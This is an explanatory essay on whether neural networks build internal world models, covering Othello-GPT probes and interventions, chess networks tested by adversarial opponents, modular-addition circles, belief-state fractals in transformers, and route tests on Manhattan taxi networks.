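The network's method also changes during the game. Nanda and colleagues found that from about move 30 it often settles on the legal moves at an earlier layer than the one where their probes can read the whole board. Late in the game most empty squares are legal moves, so a cruder method may be enough. Editing the network's internal board still changed its moves as expected in these positions, with 0.112 errors per case, so the network was still using that board. But Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026), in *From States to Dynamics*, found that the total probability the network gives to illegal moves rises as the game goes on, to 7.1% at move 58. The 0.01% error rate doesn't reflect this because it counts only the most probable move.

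Othello-GPT uses special-purpose rules to represent the state of the board and to work out legal moves from that representation. Spiegel's argument contrasted such rules with a world model, but here the rules produce one, in the sense of an internal representation of state. The evidence that the network also represents how the state changes is weaker, because it uses many partial rules tied to particular squares instead of a single rule for captures.

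Any solution with eight layers would show some of this fragmentation. A short program can loop over the squares and look in eight directions from each, but a machine that makes all these checks at once needs a separate part for each. Examined one at a time, the parts would look like many local rules, even if one general rule could generate them all. But each check in such a machine would be exact, whereas the A4 rule is only a guess. This suggests that Othello-GPT is not just an exact method spread across many units.

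A network can represent the board in a similar way for games with different rules. Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026), in *MetaOthello*, trained networks on a mixture of ordinary Othello and a variant. In one variant, a move changes the colour of only the outermost two trapped discs. Vectors that a probe had learned from one game could edit the network's representation of the board in the other almost as well as vectors learned from that other game. Another variant kept the rules but scrambled the names of the squares. When they rotated the probe directions for one version to fit those for the other, with a separate rotation for each layer, the similarity was 0.98, compared with 0.68 for random directions aligned in the same way. Each network was trained on 20 million games of each kind, so these results don't show that it could adapt to rules that were not in its training data.

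### Seven language models and 24 million games

Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, repeated the experiment with seven types of language model, from the small GPT-2 to the 7-billion-parameter Mistral. They varied the number of games and also tested the models on predicting two moves in a row. The table gives the lowest and highest error rates (in per cent) among the seven models when trained on synthetic games, with no earlier training on language.

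| Training games | One move | Two moves in a row |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 35.6–73.6 | 71.2–88.2 |
| 20,000 | 23.7–37.8 | 63.1–77.1 |
| 200,000 | 13.6–21.2 | 43.6–48.6 |
| 2 million | 7.7–16.3 | 26.4–36.3 |
| About 24 million | below 0.1 | 2.8–5.5 |

Training on language first often made the models perform worse. With 200,000 games, all seven models made more errors on single moves if they had first learned from text.

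Yuan and Søgaard also tested whether different models represent the game in the same way. They ran pairs of models on Othello games and looked for a linear map from one model's final activations to the other's. After alignment, the average similarity for synthetic games was 74% to 93% when the method could use matching positions as a guide, and 73% to 97% when it could not. They consider this considerably stronger evidence for a world model than the earlier probes. They also call it a case of grounding, but that claim depends on what counts as a world.

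The evidence from alignment looks weaker than the evidence from interventions. The aligned models had trained on only 20,000 games, and their preferred move in synthetic games was still illegal 24% to 38% of the time, so any features they shared were not enough for reliable legal play. The alignment itself should also produce some similarity, as the figure of 0.68 for random directions in Chawla and colleagues' experiment illustrates. That figure doesn't carry over directly to Yuan and Søgaard's set-up, but their table of similarities has no such baseline. The similarity could also come from features simpler than the board, such as the last move or how far the game has gone.

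### Is a target easy if it takes millions of games?

These results count against premise 2 if "easy" means that a few examples are enough. After training on 2 million games, each of the seven models still ranked an illegal move first at least 7% of the time, even though the game's rules fit in a paragraph.

The reason is probably that the board is hidden. Every capture runs along a row, column or diagonal, and the board has 38 such lines with at least three squares. Those lines can be filled with black, white or empty squares in about 131,000 ways in total. The 24 million games contain some 1.4 billion positions, so each pattern for a full row appears about 200,000 times on average, though rare ones appear far less often. If a network were given the board, it would be learning a table of moderate size from data that cover most of it many times over, much as with the 18 situations in the Game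 of Life. Othello-GPT has to learn the table while also working out the board, and an error in one capture can cause errors in later ones.

A defender of premise 2 can fairly reply that the premise includes the condition "given enough samples", and that a simulator can generate as many games as anyone wants. The games still cover only a tiny fraction of the boards one could describe, since 64 squares with three possible contents allow about 3 × 10³⁰ arrangements. So dense coverage of whole boards can't explain the result, though dense coverage of lines may explain a good part of it. A defender who makes this reply also concedes that success depended on an unlimited supply of random legal games. The championship collection that Yuan and Søgaard used has about 133,000 games, roughly 1/180 of the synthetic set.

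Earlier tenfold increases in data had typically cut the one-move error by about half, but the last step in the table, from 2 million games to 24 million, cut it at least 77-fold. A drop this large might mean that the networks switched methods rather than gradually improving through denser sampling. But more games may also have meant more training steps, which could explain the drop instead.

Results from championship games suggest that a low one-move error rate can overstate what a network has learned. Models trained on these games, again without earlier training on language, had one-move error rates of 3.6% to 5.7%, lower than those of the models trained on 2 million synthetic games. For two moves in a row, their error rates were 21.9% to 28.1%, and they lost most of their advantage over the synthetic-game models. Strong players choose from a narrow range of moves, so a network can often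 produce a legal move by choosing a familiar one.

### Chess gives a less favourable picture

Research on chess came before Othello-GPT and helped inspire it. In 2021 Toshniwal and colleagues trained transformers on lists of chess moves and concluded from the predicted moves that the networks kept track of the board. In 2024 Adam Karvonen reached a similar conclusion using probes, which he also used to look for the players' skill.

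In *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, Balogh and Jelasity (2026) trained 24 such networks, on between 500,000 and 16 million games, and had opponents try to provoke illegal moves. All 24 made illegal moves. One network, trained to predict the next token in 10 million random games, made an illegal move in 17% of games when White played the network's own preferred legal moves. It did so in 67% of games against random moves, and in 97% against an opponent that chose moves to make an illegal reply as likely as possible.

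Another opponent chose moves to maximize the error in a probe's reading of the board. It succeeded in 54% of games, less often than random play. One would expect it to do better if the network relied on the board that the probe reads. Balogh and Jelasity conclude that in most of their networks the decoded board has no causal role in the choice of moves, the opposite of the result for Othello-GPT. However, their probes read only the last layer, so they could have missed a board that a chess network uses in its middle layers. In Othello-GPT, the nonlinear probe's error rises from 1.7% at the seventh layer to 4.6% at the eighth, and the most effective interventions begin at an earlier layer.

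Walker and Lyons (2026), in *Chess-World-Model*, trained networks to output the full position after every move of 10 million human games, so no probes were needed. Scores on new human games levelled off near 18 million parameters, but designs still scored differently on random legal games of the same length at 43 million. At the two smallest sizes, recurrent networks, which carry a state forward from one move to the next, did far better than transformers. This fits the idea that a transformer's fixed number of layers makes it hard to track a board.

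Game networks can learn more than heuristics about the current position. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues found that Leela Chess Zero, a strong chess program, represents good future moves internally and depends on these representations in some positions. But Leela receives the board as input, so this result does not show whether a network can recover a board from a list of moves.

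### What Ng and Mitchell make of Othello-GPT

In *Does AI Understand the World?*, Andrew Ng says that the network discovered the board and the rules for placing pieces on it. He also has "little doubt" that language models trained on human text build world models. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) also treats Othello-GPT as a compelling positive example.

The first claim has held up well, and the later experiments with linear probes and simpler interventions support it more strongly than the work Ng had in mind. The evidence doesn't fully support the second, because the parts of the network that researchers have been able to interpret contain only fragments of the rules. The third is about text, so experiments on Othello can't establish it alone.

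Melanie Mitchell recounts in *LLMs and World Models, Part 2* how she changed her mind about the case. The nonlinear probes did not impress her, but the linear ones did, especially after she and some collaborators tried and failed to disprove the result. The later report on heuristics gave her reason for doubt. She accepts that the network's representation of the board affects its moves, but she also expects a world model to be abstract and easy to use. If the report is right, she writes, Othello-GPT is less like an orrery than like Ptolemy's system of epicycles, which predicted the positions of the planets by piling circles on circles. She adds that it could not easily adapt to a 10-by-10 board.

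Othello-GPT has no tokens for the extra squares, so nobody can run that test on it as it stands. A fairer version would add the new tokens and count how many games the network must train on before it plays legally on the larger board. If it had already learned a general rule for captures, it should need relatively few. If it depends on rules like the one for A4, it would have to learn new ones for every line that the larger board adds or extends.

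## When does structure found inside a network tell us something about the network?

The case that Othello-GPT models the world rests on a representation of the board that researchers found in its activations. But a probe can find structure in almost any large collection of numbers, and sometimes that structure comes from the data or the probe rather than the network. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg wrote their definition of a world model partly to exclude such cases.

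### The definition

Their example is a robot vacuum cleaner that steers by camera. The world W is the state of the living room. An observation function α maps this state to data X, the camera images. The network is a function f from the images to outputs Y, the motor commands. Cutting the network at some layer splits f into two functions, f₁ from the images to the activations Z at that layer and f₂ from Z to the commands.

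The world model M is something much simpler than the room, such as the robot's position on a floor plan. Two functions lead to it. The first, φ₁, goes straight from the world to the model, as when someone looks at the room and marks the robot's position on the plan. The second, g, is a probe, which goes from the activations to the model. The activations contain the model if both routes from the room end at the same mark:

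φ₁(w) = g(f₁(α(w))) for every state w of the world

Mathematicians say the diagram of these functions commutes. Real networks satisfy the equation only approximately, and Li, Viégas and Wattenberg treat an approximate match as evidence of a model that explains part of the network's behaviour.

So far the definition excludes nothing. For any g, we can define φ₁ as the result of photographing the room, running f₁ and applying g, and the equation then holds by construction. Both functions must therefore come from classes of simple functions that the researcher fixes in advance. The usual choice for g is linear functions. Choosing a class for φ₁ is harder when W is the real world. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg suggest functions that a person can interpret, but admit this is vague.

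Even with simple functions, M might be a trivial consequence of the data or the task, or the network might not use it. They add a condition to rule out each case.

### Structure that was already in the input

A world model is "learned" only if no equally simple function can read it from the input X.

Programs such as word2vec assign each word a list of numbers, and researchers found that one direction in these lists corresponds to gender and another to the relation between a country and its capital. Counting which words occur near each other and compressing the table with a standard linear method gives a very similar result, so the directions may not show that the program has worked out facts about the world. If a network received those counts as input, finding the same directions inside it would not show that it had learned them. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg say that more work is needed before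 anyone can say that language models learned the maps of cities found inside them.

Their other example is a theorem that Floris Takens published around 1980. Suppose n numbers describe the state of a system, a fixed smooth rule moves it forward one step at a time, and we can measure only one quantity at each step. Although each measurement loses most of the state, Takens proved that, under mild conditions, 2n + 1 successive measurements together contain a smoothly deformed copy of the whole state.

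A point that moves round a circle by a fixed angle ω at each step shows how this can happen. If we record only its horizontal position, x = cos θ, we can't tell whether it is on the upper or lower half. The next measurement is cos(θ + ω) = cos θ cos ω − sin θ sin ω. Rearranging gives the missing coordinate:

sin θ = (x cos ω − x′)/sin ω

where x′ is the next measurement. Two measurements are enough here, and the formula is linear in them. A linear probe could therefore find the full circle in the raw data, before any network has processed it. In general the copy that Takens's theorem guarantees may be bent, so a linear probe on the data could fail. Finding a bent copy of the state in a network's activations is therefore no surprise, while finding the true coordinates along straight directions might be.

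A linear probe can fit more when it has more numbers to work with, so it can be hard to compare a probe on the input fairly with a probe on the activations. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg suggest using a control from earlier research on probes, in which f₁ is replaced with a random function and the probe is fitted again. If the probe does just as well, its success is not evidence of what the network learned.

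Random networks can do very well on this test. In *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026) encoded the two coordinates of points in a square as 256 cosine waves and fed these to a small network with random weights. Once the network was about 100 units wide, a linear probe recovered the coordinates almost perfectly, as it did from a network trained to report them. Premise 3 of the objection therefore holds when "success" means a high probe score on a wide network without a control.

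Kutluozen and colleagues could still distinguish the two networks by reversing the probe and predicting the activations from the coordinates. In networks with 1,024 units, the coordinates explained about 20% of the variation in activations in the random network, 78% in the trained network, and 99% when training also penalized large weights. A low score on the reversed test doesn't prove that the coordinates are absent, because a network could encode them faithfully along a curve.

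Ordinary training does not always make features of the environment easier to decode than they are in an untrained network. *Improving World Models using Deep Supervision with Linear Probes* (2025) added a term to a recurrent network's training objective that rewarded making some of these features easy to decode. Other features became easier to decode than in an untrained network only when that term had a large weight.

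### Structure that the task requires or the network ignores

A world model is "emergent" only if no equally simple function can read it from the output Y. If researchers train a network to report whether a review is favourable, they shouldn't be surprised to find that information in its last few layers. (Other writers use "emergent" for abilities that appear suddenly during training, which is a different idea.)

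The remaining condition, that the model be "causal", excludes structure that the network never uses. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg choose some aspect of the output and require that M determine it. Their example is a network that researchers at OpenAI trained in 2017 to predict the next character of Amazon reviews. One unit tracked whether the review was favourable. The network wrote negative text when the researchers held that unit at zero and positive text when they held it at one. The unit doesn't determine which character comes next, so it is only a partial model. If M determines the whole output, the model is "causally complete", which they think unlikely in a system like ChatGPT.

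They also recommend testing whether M still determines the output on activations that no ordinary input produces, as the interventions on Othello-GPT did.

### Two circles

If a network receives points on a circle as coordinates (cos θ, sin θ), we learn nothing about the network by finding a circle in its activations. The circle was already in the input, and a layer of random weights would usually keep it, perhaps stretched into an ellipse.

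In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to add two numbers and give the remainder after division by 113, so that 100 + 20 gives 7. The network received each number as a list of 113 digits, all 0 except for a single 1. Any two of these lists are equally far apart, so in the input 5 is no closer to 6 than to 90.

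The network's first step gives each number its own list of 128 values. A linear probe fitted to all the numbers would be useless here, because even 113 lists of 128 random values would almost certainly be linearly independent, and some linear function would then place them on a circle or any other shape. Nanda and colleagues instead measured how strongly the values repeat at each of 56 possible frequencies as the number increases. Random values would be spread over all 56 frequencies, but the network's were concentrated at six, and its later layers mainly used five: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

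Each frequency k arranges the numbers on a circle, with a at the angle wa, where w = 2πk/113. The rest of the network adds angles by using a school identity, along with the matching one for the sine:

cos(w(a + b)) = cos wa cos wb − sin wa sin wb

It then gives each possible answer c a score proportional to cos(w(a + b − c)), which is highest when c is the correct remainder. With one circle, the correct answer would score 1 and the next-best answer 0.998. But numbers that are close on one circle are usually far apart on another, so if the five circles have equal weight, the correct answer scores 5 and the next-best about 2.6.

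Nanda and colleagues removed parts of the computation to check whether the network uses the circles. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the output scores made the predictions clearly worse, while keeping only those five made them better. When they deleted the ten directions that carry the sines and cosines of the sum, the network did worse than if it had given every answer equal probability.

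The circles also revealed a change in the network before the test score did. The network trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs and soon memorized them, but it still failed on the rest. The circles formed between about the 1,400th and 9,400th passes through the training data. Accuracy on new pairs jumped to nearly 100% only after that.

If "simple" means linear, neither the circle for the sum nor the circle for a single input meets both formal conditions. The circle for the sum counts as learned, because a linear function of the two inputs can only add a value for a to a value for b, and no such total matches cos(w(a + b)). But it doesn't count as emergent, because the output has a separate score for each of the 113 answers, and a weighted sum of those scores gives the circle back. The circle for a single input counts as emergent but not learned, because a linear function can read it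 from the input but not from the output. When each symbol has its own digit or score, a linear function can assign any value to each symbol, so requiring linearity excludes very little. The evidence for this network is convincing because Nanda and colleagues traced the circles through the weights from the inputs to the answer.

Finding that the inputs lie on a circle would not have been enough to identify the network's method. In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) describe two kinds of network that both start by placing the numbers on circles. The "clock" adds the angles as above, while the "pizza" averages the two points. The average lies in the direction of half the summed angle, or exactly opposite, at a distance from the centre that depends on a − b, so the later layers have to do a different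 computation. McCracken and colleagues argue that both kinds carry out the same, more abstract method, in which each frequency narrows the answer to a set of candidates and the sets overlap at the right answer.

### A fractal predicted in advance

Researchers found the circles in the modular addition network first and explained them afterwards, whereas in research on belief states they use a theory to predict the shape before looking for it.

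The theory concerns hidden Markov models, which move at random among states that an observer can't see and emit a visible symbol at each step. *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024) uses a version of one called Mess3, which has three states, each with its own symbol (A, B or C). At each step, the process stays in its current state with probability 0.9 and moves to each of the others with probability 0.05. It then emits the symbol of the state it is now in with probability 0.85 and each of the other symbols with probability 0.075.

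An observer who knows these numbers can keep a belief state, which is a probability for each hidden state given the symbols so far. After each symbol, the observer works out where the process is likely to have moved, multiplies each state's probability by the chance that it would emit that symbol, and rescales the results to add up to 1. If the observer starts with equal probabilities and sees an A, the probabilities become 85%, 7.5% and 7.5%. A B after that would change them to 36%, 59% and 5%, while a second A would raise the first state's probability to 97%.

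Three probabilities that add up to 1 correspond to a point in a triangle. Each symbol maps the triangle to a smaller, distorted copy of itself, shifted towards one corner. Applying the three maps repeatedly, in every possible order, produces a fractal.

Shai and colleagues trained a transformer only to predict the next symbol. They recorded the 64 activations at its last layer for every possible input, fitted a linear probe from these to the three probabilities, and plotted the results, which formed the fractal. The fractal was absent at the start of training and sharpened gradually. It also appeared on held-out inputs when they fitted the probe to only 20% of the data. When they shuffled the sets of probabilities among the inputs, the probe placed every point at the centre of the triangle, so it could not have produced the fractal from arbitrary activations.

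### The objection that any good predictor must contain it

The obvious reply is that the fractal had to be there. The belief state summarizes everything in the past that helps to predict the future, so a network that predicts well must have that information somewhere. If the structure was certain to appear, then by finding it we learn nothing about the network that we could not have inferred from its prediction score.

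For Mess3 this objection is very strong. Applying the probabilities above, if b is the belief that the process is in the first state, then

P(next symbol is A) = 0.114 + 0.659b

and the same holds for the other two states. The correct next-symbol probabilities are thus a shrunken copy of the belief state, and anyone who plotted them would see the fractal without opening the network. As Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, point out, no linear probe can distinguish the two in this process. In the terms of the definition, the belief state is not emergent if we take the output to be the probabilities.

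Shai and colleagues also trained a transformer on a process in which different beliefs can give the same next-symbol probabilities. It repeatedly emits two random bits followed by a third that is 1 if the first two differ and 0 if they match. Suppose an observer knows that the first bit of a group has just appeared. Whether it was 0 or 1, the next bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so the next-symbol probabilities are the same. But the two beliefs differ, because the third bit will depend on the first. The process has 36 belief states, many of which share their next-symbol probabilities. Distances between the network's representations of these states closely matched distances between the beliefs (R² = 0.95, where 1 is a perfect match) but poorly matched distances between next-symbol probabilities (R² = 0.31). Shai and colleagues had to give the probe the activations of all the layers together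 to get this result, because no single layer contained the whole pattern.

A defender of the objection can say that this information was also necessary, since a network that discarded it would predict the third bit badly. But the network need not store the information in any particular form. A transformer can look back at all the earlier symbols, so its need to store a summary of them is less obvious than a recurrent network's. Shai and colleagues cite a transformer with hand-set weights that predicts this same process perfectly, even though the beliefs are not linearly readable in it. So training produced the straight directions, which the task did not guarantee.

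The best reply is a prediction that does not follow from optimal inference. Belief updating happens step by step, with each result depending on the last, but an attention layer, the part of a transformer that combines information from different positions, handles all the earlier symbols at once and adds up their contributions. In *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025) worked out what belief updating would look like under that restriction. The network would start from the long-run probabilities of the states and add a separate correction for each earlier symbol, as if that symbol were the only evidence. For Mess3, the size of the correction should shrink by a fixed factor with each step back, 0.55 in one of their settings.

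This calculation gives a different fractal, one that an ideal observer would never produce. Piotrowski and colleagues found it in small transformers after the attention layer, and the ordinary fractal appeared only after the next layer. Attention to earlier symbols also faded at about the predicted rate. They found the shapes with principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which activations vary most and uses no information about beliefs. However, they sometimes rotated the result slightly to match the theory. Simplex (2025), the research organization behind much of this work, says in its *Progress Report* that the theory works well for these intermediate activations, "though not perfectly".

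The final Mess3 fractal would have appeared in the outputs of any good predictor, but the intermediate one would not. Confirming the prediction of an intermediate fractal therefore shows how these networks compute their answers. It is also some evidence about how they update the state, which the original experiment did not test.

### Testing whether the network uses its beliefs

Shai and colleagues did not intervene on the directions they found. Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026) did, using the same trained network, in *Pretty Linear Liars*. They fitted the same kind of probe, ordinary least squares, and it recovered the beliefs almost perfectly. But when they moved the activations in the plane the probe had picked out, the network's predictions hardly changed.

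The reason is that, once the activations are split into uncorrelated directions, the probe's weight on each direction is that direction's covariance with the belief divided by its variance. A direction in which the activations barely vary can therefore get an enormous weight even if its covariance with the belief is tiny. In this network, a single direction with a variance of about 10⁻¹⁸ held over 90% of the probe's squared weight.

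Emneby and colleagues then used ridge regression, which penalizes large weights. They tried about a dozen penalties and kept the one that gave the best control over the output. This probe's squared error in reading the beliefs was about 40 times larger, but its error in steering the output was about 110 times smaller. It also picked out a plane fairly close to the one they found by searching directly for control. So the network does use something like the belief state, but the most accurate probe did not find the plane the network uses.

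The problem with Mess3 remains, because these activations come from the very end of the network, where the belief is equivalent to the prediction, so changing one should change the other. Tests on other processes and at earlier layers are more informative. Balcells and colleagues prompted six open language models with 20,000 symbols from each of 40 hidden Markov models, most of which they designed for the study. In two of the four families, linear probes recovered the beliefs from the models' activations better than they could be recovered from the true next-symbol probabilities. When the researchers replaced the belief in the last ten positions with one from a different history, the models' predictions moved to match the new belief, but injecting a random belief did not have this effect.

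Balcells and colleagues acknowledge that these shifts could come entirely from the part of the belief that determines the next symbol. The language models were also far from ideal observers, typically predicting about as well as a method that uses only the last three to five symbols. *Beliefs in feedback* (2026) reports a similar intervention on transformers that had learned to predict interacting agents. Replacing the belief about one agent shifted the predictions towards those the new belief implied.

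Controls can also show how much of a good probe score depends on knowing how the state changes. *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (2026) steered one language model among eight hidden states as it wrote, then trained a second model on the text. A probe could read the ideal observer's beliefs from the second model. It could also read them fairly well from a control model that had seen the eight states equally often, because a long enough run of text in one state makes that state easy to recognize. The control's R² was only about 0.08 lower. The paper attributes this difference to the second model's knowledge of which states tend to follow which, so only this small part of the score is evidence for a world model in the stronger sense.

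## Does a high score mean that the rules were learned?

The probes and interventions described so far require access to a network's activations. Researchers can also look for a world model using only the network's outputs, by comparing how it continues different histories. If two histories lead to the same state, the rules allow the same continuations after both, and a network that has learned the rules should too.

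### States as sets of continuations

This idea comes from automata theory. A deterministic finite automaton is a machine with a finite number of states, one of which is the starting state, and a table that gives the next state for every combination of state and input symbol. One example is a lift in a four-floor building, where the state is the floor the lift is on. It starts on floor 1, and the symbols U and D move it up or down one floor. D is illegal on floor 1, and U is illegal on floor 4.

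The histories U and UUD both leave the lift on floor 2, so the same continuations are legal after both. Floors 2 and 3 are harder to tell apart, because the lift can go up or down from either. Distinguishing them takes a sequence of at least two moves, such as UU, which is legal from floor 2 but not from floor 3.

The Myhill-Nerode theorem, from the late 1950s, makes this precise. Two histories belong to the same group if they allow exactly the same continuations. If the number of groups is finite, a finite automaton can represent the rules, and the smallest one has one state for each group, which every history in that group reaches. Someone with a complete list of legal sequences could work out that the lift has four states without knowing that the states are floors.

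Vafa and colleagues, in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, use this theorem to criticize the usual test, which checks whether a network's most probable next move is legal. A network that accepts exactly the legal next moves after every possible history also gets every longer continuation right, because each continuation is a series of single moves. But a network can be right about nearly every next move without tracking the state at all.

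"Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model" uses the example of a version of Connect 4 in which two players drop discs into seven columns until the board is full, even if someone gets four in a row. The state is the number of discs in each column. A program that always gives each column a probability of 1/7 stores nothing about the board, but it can pick an illegal move only when a column is full. On a board with 1,000 rows, it picks a legal move in more than 99% of states. Even on an ordinary six-row board, its choice is legal six times out of seven if every combination of column heights is equally likely.

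### Compression and distinction

Vafa and colleagues propose two tests that look further ahead. The compression test takes two histories that lead to the same state and checks whether the network accepts the same continuations after both. The distinction test takes two histories that lead to different states and checks whether the network recognizes which continuations are allowed after one but not the other. For example, if one history ends on floor 2 of the lift and the other on floor 3, the network should accept UU only after the first.

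A trained network gives every move some probability, so Vafa and colleagues count a move as accepted only if its probability is above 1%. To test compression, they sample 30 complete continuations of the first history, using only accepted moves, and check whether each move is also accepted when the same continuation follows the second history. The pair of histories fails if any move falls below the threshold. The compression score is the share of pairs that pass.

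Distinction has two scores. Recall is the share of continuations legal only after the first history that the network also accepts only after the first. Precision is the share of continuations the network accepts only after the first history that really are legal only after the first. The Connect 4 program shows why the compression test isn't enough by itself. It accepts every continuation after every history, so it gets a perfect score for compression and zero for distinction recall.

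Of the two original versions of Othello-GPT, the one trained on random legal games scored 0.98 for compression, 0.99 for distinction precision and 1.00 for recall, while the one trained on championship games scored 0.00, 0.65 and 0.27. The threshold may explain part of this gap, because a network trained on strong play gives bad moves a low probability even when they are legal, and the tests then count those moves as rejected. But the network trained on random games also did better in an experiment that doesn't use the threshold. When Vafa and colleagues replaced one in ten of the networks' moves with random legal ones, that network still completed 97% of games without an illegal move, and the one trained on championship games completed 5%.

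So premise 3 of the objection, that a good approximator would succeed without modelling the target, holds if success means a high next-move score in a game like this Connect 4. The premise looks much weaker if success means passing both tests, which the program does not do and the version of Othello-GPT trained on synthetic games does almost perfectly.

Vafa and colleagues also ran the tests on language models, using puzzles about how three people are seated. GPT-4, since surpassed by newer models, solved every puzzle that had enough clues to fix the arrangement, but scored only 0.21 for compression. When two sets of clues left the same arrangements possible, it usually gave different verdicts on the same further clue, depending on which set it had seen.

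### A street map that nobody drew

The best-known results concern Manhattan taxi rides. Vafa and colleagues took the pickup and drop-off points of real rides and represented the streets as 4,580 intersections joined by 9,846 one-way links, each labelled with one of eight compass directions. The network is trained on sequences of directions without ever receiving this map. Each sequence gives the origin, the destination and then the turns, such as N, NW or E, followed by a marker for the end of the ride.

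They trained one network on the shortest routes between the pickup and drop-off points, a second on the shortest routes after randomly lengthening the streets to imitate traffic, and a third on random walks. All three did well on ordinary measures. For new pairs of origins and destinations, 96% to 99% of their routes were valid, and 97% of the first network's routes were the shortest possible. The table gives their scores on the tests.

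| Training routes | Legal next turn | Probe for current intersection | Compression | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Shortest with traffic | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| Random walks | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

Unlike in Connect 4, random guessing would do badly here. The average intersection has about two exits, so a random choice among the eight directions would be legal only about a quarter of the time. The networks had clearly learned something about the streets. But the random-walk network's compression score fell from 100% to 50% when Vafa and colleagues compared whole continuations instead of only single next turns.

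This network's scores depend partly on the threshold. In a smaller set of trials, lowering the threshold from 1% to 0.01% raised its compression score from 0.46 to 0.79, while both distinction scores stayed at 0.97 or above. At 0.0001%, compression reached 0.99 but distinction recall fell to 0.11. No threshold tested gave a perfect score on every measure, but at some the network came much closer than it does in the table. The other two networks did poorly at every threshold.

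Vafa and colleagues also drew the map that the networks' routes implied. They sampled 6,400 routes and traced each one over the true intersections, following real streets where possible. When a route made an illegal turn, their program added a false street in that direction, choosing the one that let the route continue longest. The random-walk network's map contained streets labelled northwest that led east, and others that would need flyovers to cross neighbouring streets. As a control, they inserted random errors into correct routes at the network's own error rate. The map drawn from these routes was much cleaner, so they concluded that the network's errors were not just occasional slips in writing out turns from a correct map.

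Finally, they forced detours by sometimes replacing the network's turn with another legal one, always leaving a way to reach the destination. Replacing 1% of turns with random legal ones cut the shortest-route network's share of valid rides from 99% to 69%, and replacing 10% cut it to 8%. The random-walk network was much more robust, with 97% valid rides when half the turns were replaced and 74% when three quarters were. With three quarters replaced, its share fell to 51% if the replacement was always the legal turn to which the network gave the lowest probability.

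### More training and different training

The random-walk network had passed through its data only once. In *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025) trained smaller networks on the same walks for six passes. They gave one network the extra objective of predicting its own next internal state from the current one and the next turn. This should encourage it to keep a compact summary of its position, since it can't look back at the whole list of turns when making that prediction. All their networks named legal turns 100% of the time, but their compression scores ranged from 0.32 to 0.71. The network with the extra objective had the highest score, while ordinary next-token prediction scored 0.65. Its reconstructed map also had fewer false streets, and most of those were local.

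For the shortest-route data, changing the objective helped very little. Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement*, trained networks for 30 passes, some to predict four or eight turns ahead. At least 99% of the routes were valid and a probe identified the current intersection 93% to 97% of the time, but compression stayed between 0.11 and 0.14.

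### Opponents that search for mistakes

Forced detours are a fairly mild way to look for errors. Balogh and Jelasity, whose chess networks all made illegal moves, used opponents that search for weaknesses. They test only for soundness, meaning that the network never chooses an illegal move after a series of legal moves. They don't require it to accept every legal move, because a 1967 theorem shows that no method can always learn a rule system exactly from legal sequences alone, even when the rules form a finite automaton. Their approach also needs no probability threshold, since they look only at the move the network plays.

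The opponents always play White and make only legal moves. The strongest one chooses the moves most likely to draw an illegal reply. A fifth opponent, added to the four already described, plays the legal moves to which the network assigns the lowest probability. Each game starts from one of 1,000 ten-move openings in the training data. The 24 networks were trained on six collections of games using four methods. Some methods taught the network all the legal moves at once, and some also trained it to make the board easy to read.

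The networks trained on the largest collections chose legal moves 99.75% to 99.98% of the time in new games. The network with the highest figure had learned from 16 million human games and had been taught all the legal moves at once. It still broke the rules in 91% of games against an opponent that played random legal moves. Many of these failures came after move 150, the length of the longest games in the training data, when networks of this kind suddenly became unreliable. Passing that length would not be expected to cause failures in a network that worked only from the current position.

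When games began with a familiar opening, the network trained on the same human games by ordinary next-token prediction was much more robust. The strongest opponent made it break the rules in fewer than 40% of games. When Balogh and Jelasity began the games with 60 random legal moves instead, the figure rose to 86%. They suggest that a network trained on good play keeps returning to familiar kinds of position, so its weaknesses seldom show.

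The opponent that chose the least likely moves, as in the harsher Manhattan detours, usually caused no more failures than random play, so surviving such detours is weak evidence that a network is sound. The overall failure rates also combine illegal moves with wrong predictions that the game was over. Those wrong predictions made up about half of the failures behind the 97% rate for the network trained on 10 million random games.

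A single illegal move proves that a network is not sound. It doesn't show whether the network learned the wrong rules, lost track of the board, or represents the board correctly but doesn't always use that representation.

### Inside the random-walk network

In *World Modeling in Transformers*, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) tried to settle this for TaxiGPT, their name for the Manhattan network trained on random walks. It has 48 layers with 1,600 activations each. For every intersection, they averaged the activations over many visits and subtracted the overall average to get a characteristic direction for it. To read the taxi's position during a new ride, they found the intersection whose average was closest to the current activations. At layer 18, this gave the correct intersection at least 90% of the time for 99.6% of intersections.

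To test whether the network uses these directions, they "teleported" the taxi. Suppose the taxi is at intersection X, one turn from its destination, and a different turn would reach the destination from another intersection, T. The researchers subtracted X's direction from the activations at layer 11 and added T's. If the network relies on these directions to locate the taxi, it should now choose the turn that leads from T to the destination. It did so at least once for 99.3% of the intersections they could test, and more than half the time for 94.0%. In a sample of 200 cases, the edit worked 93% of the time. The network never chose that turn without an edit, and chose it 8% of the time when they used the directions of random intersections.

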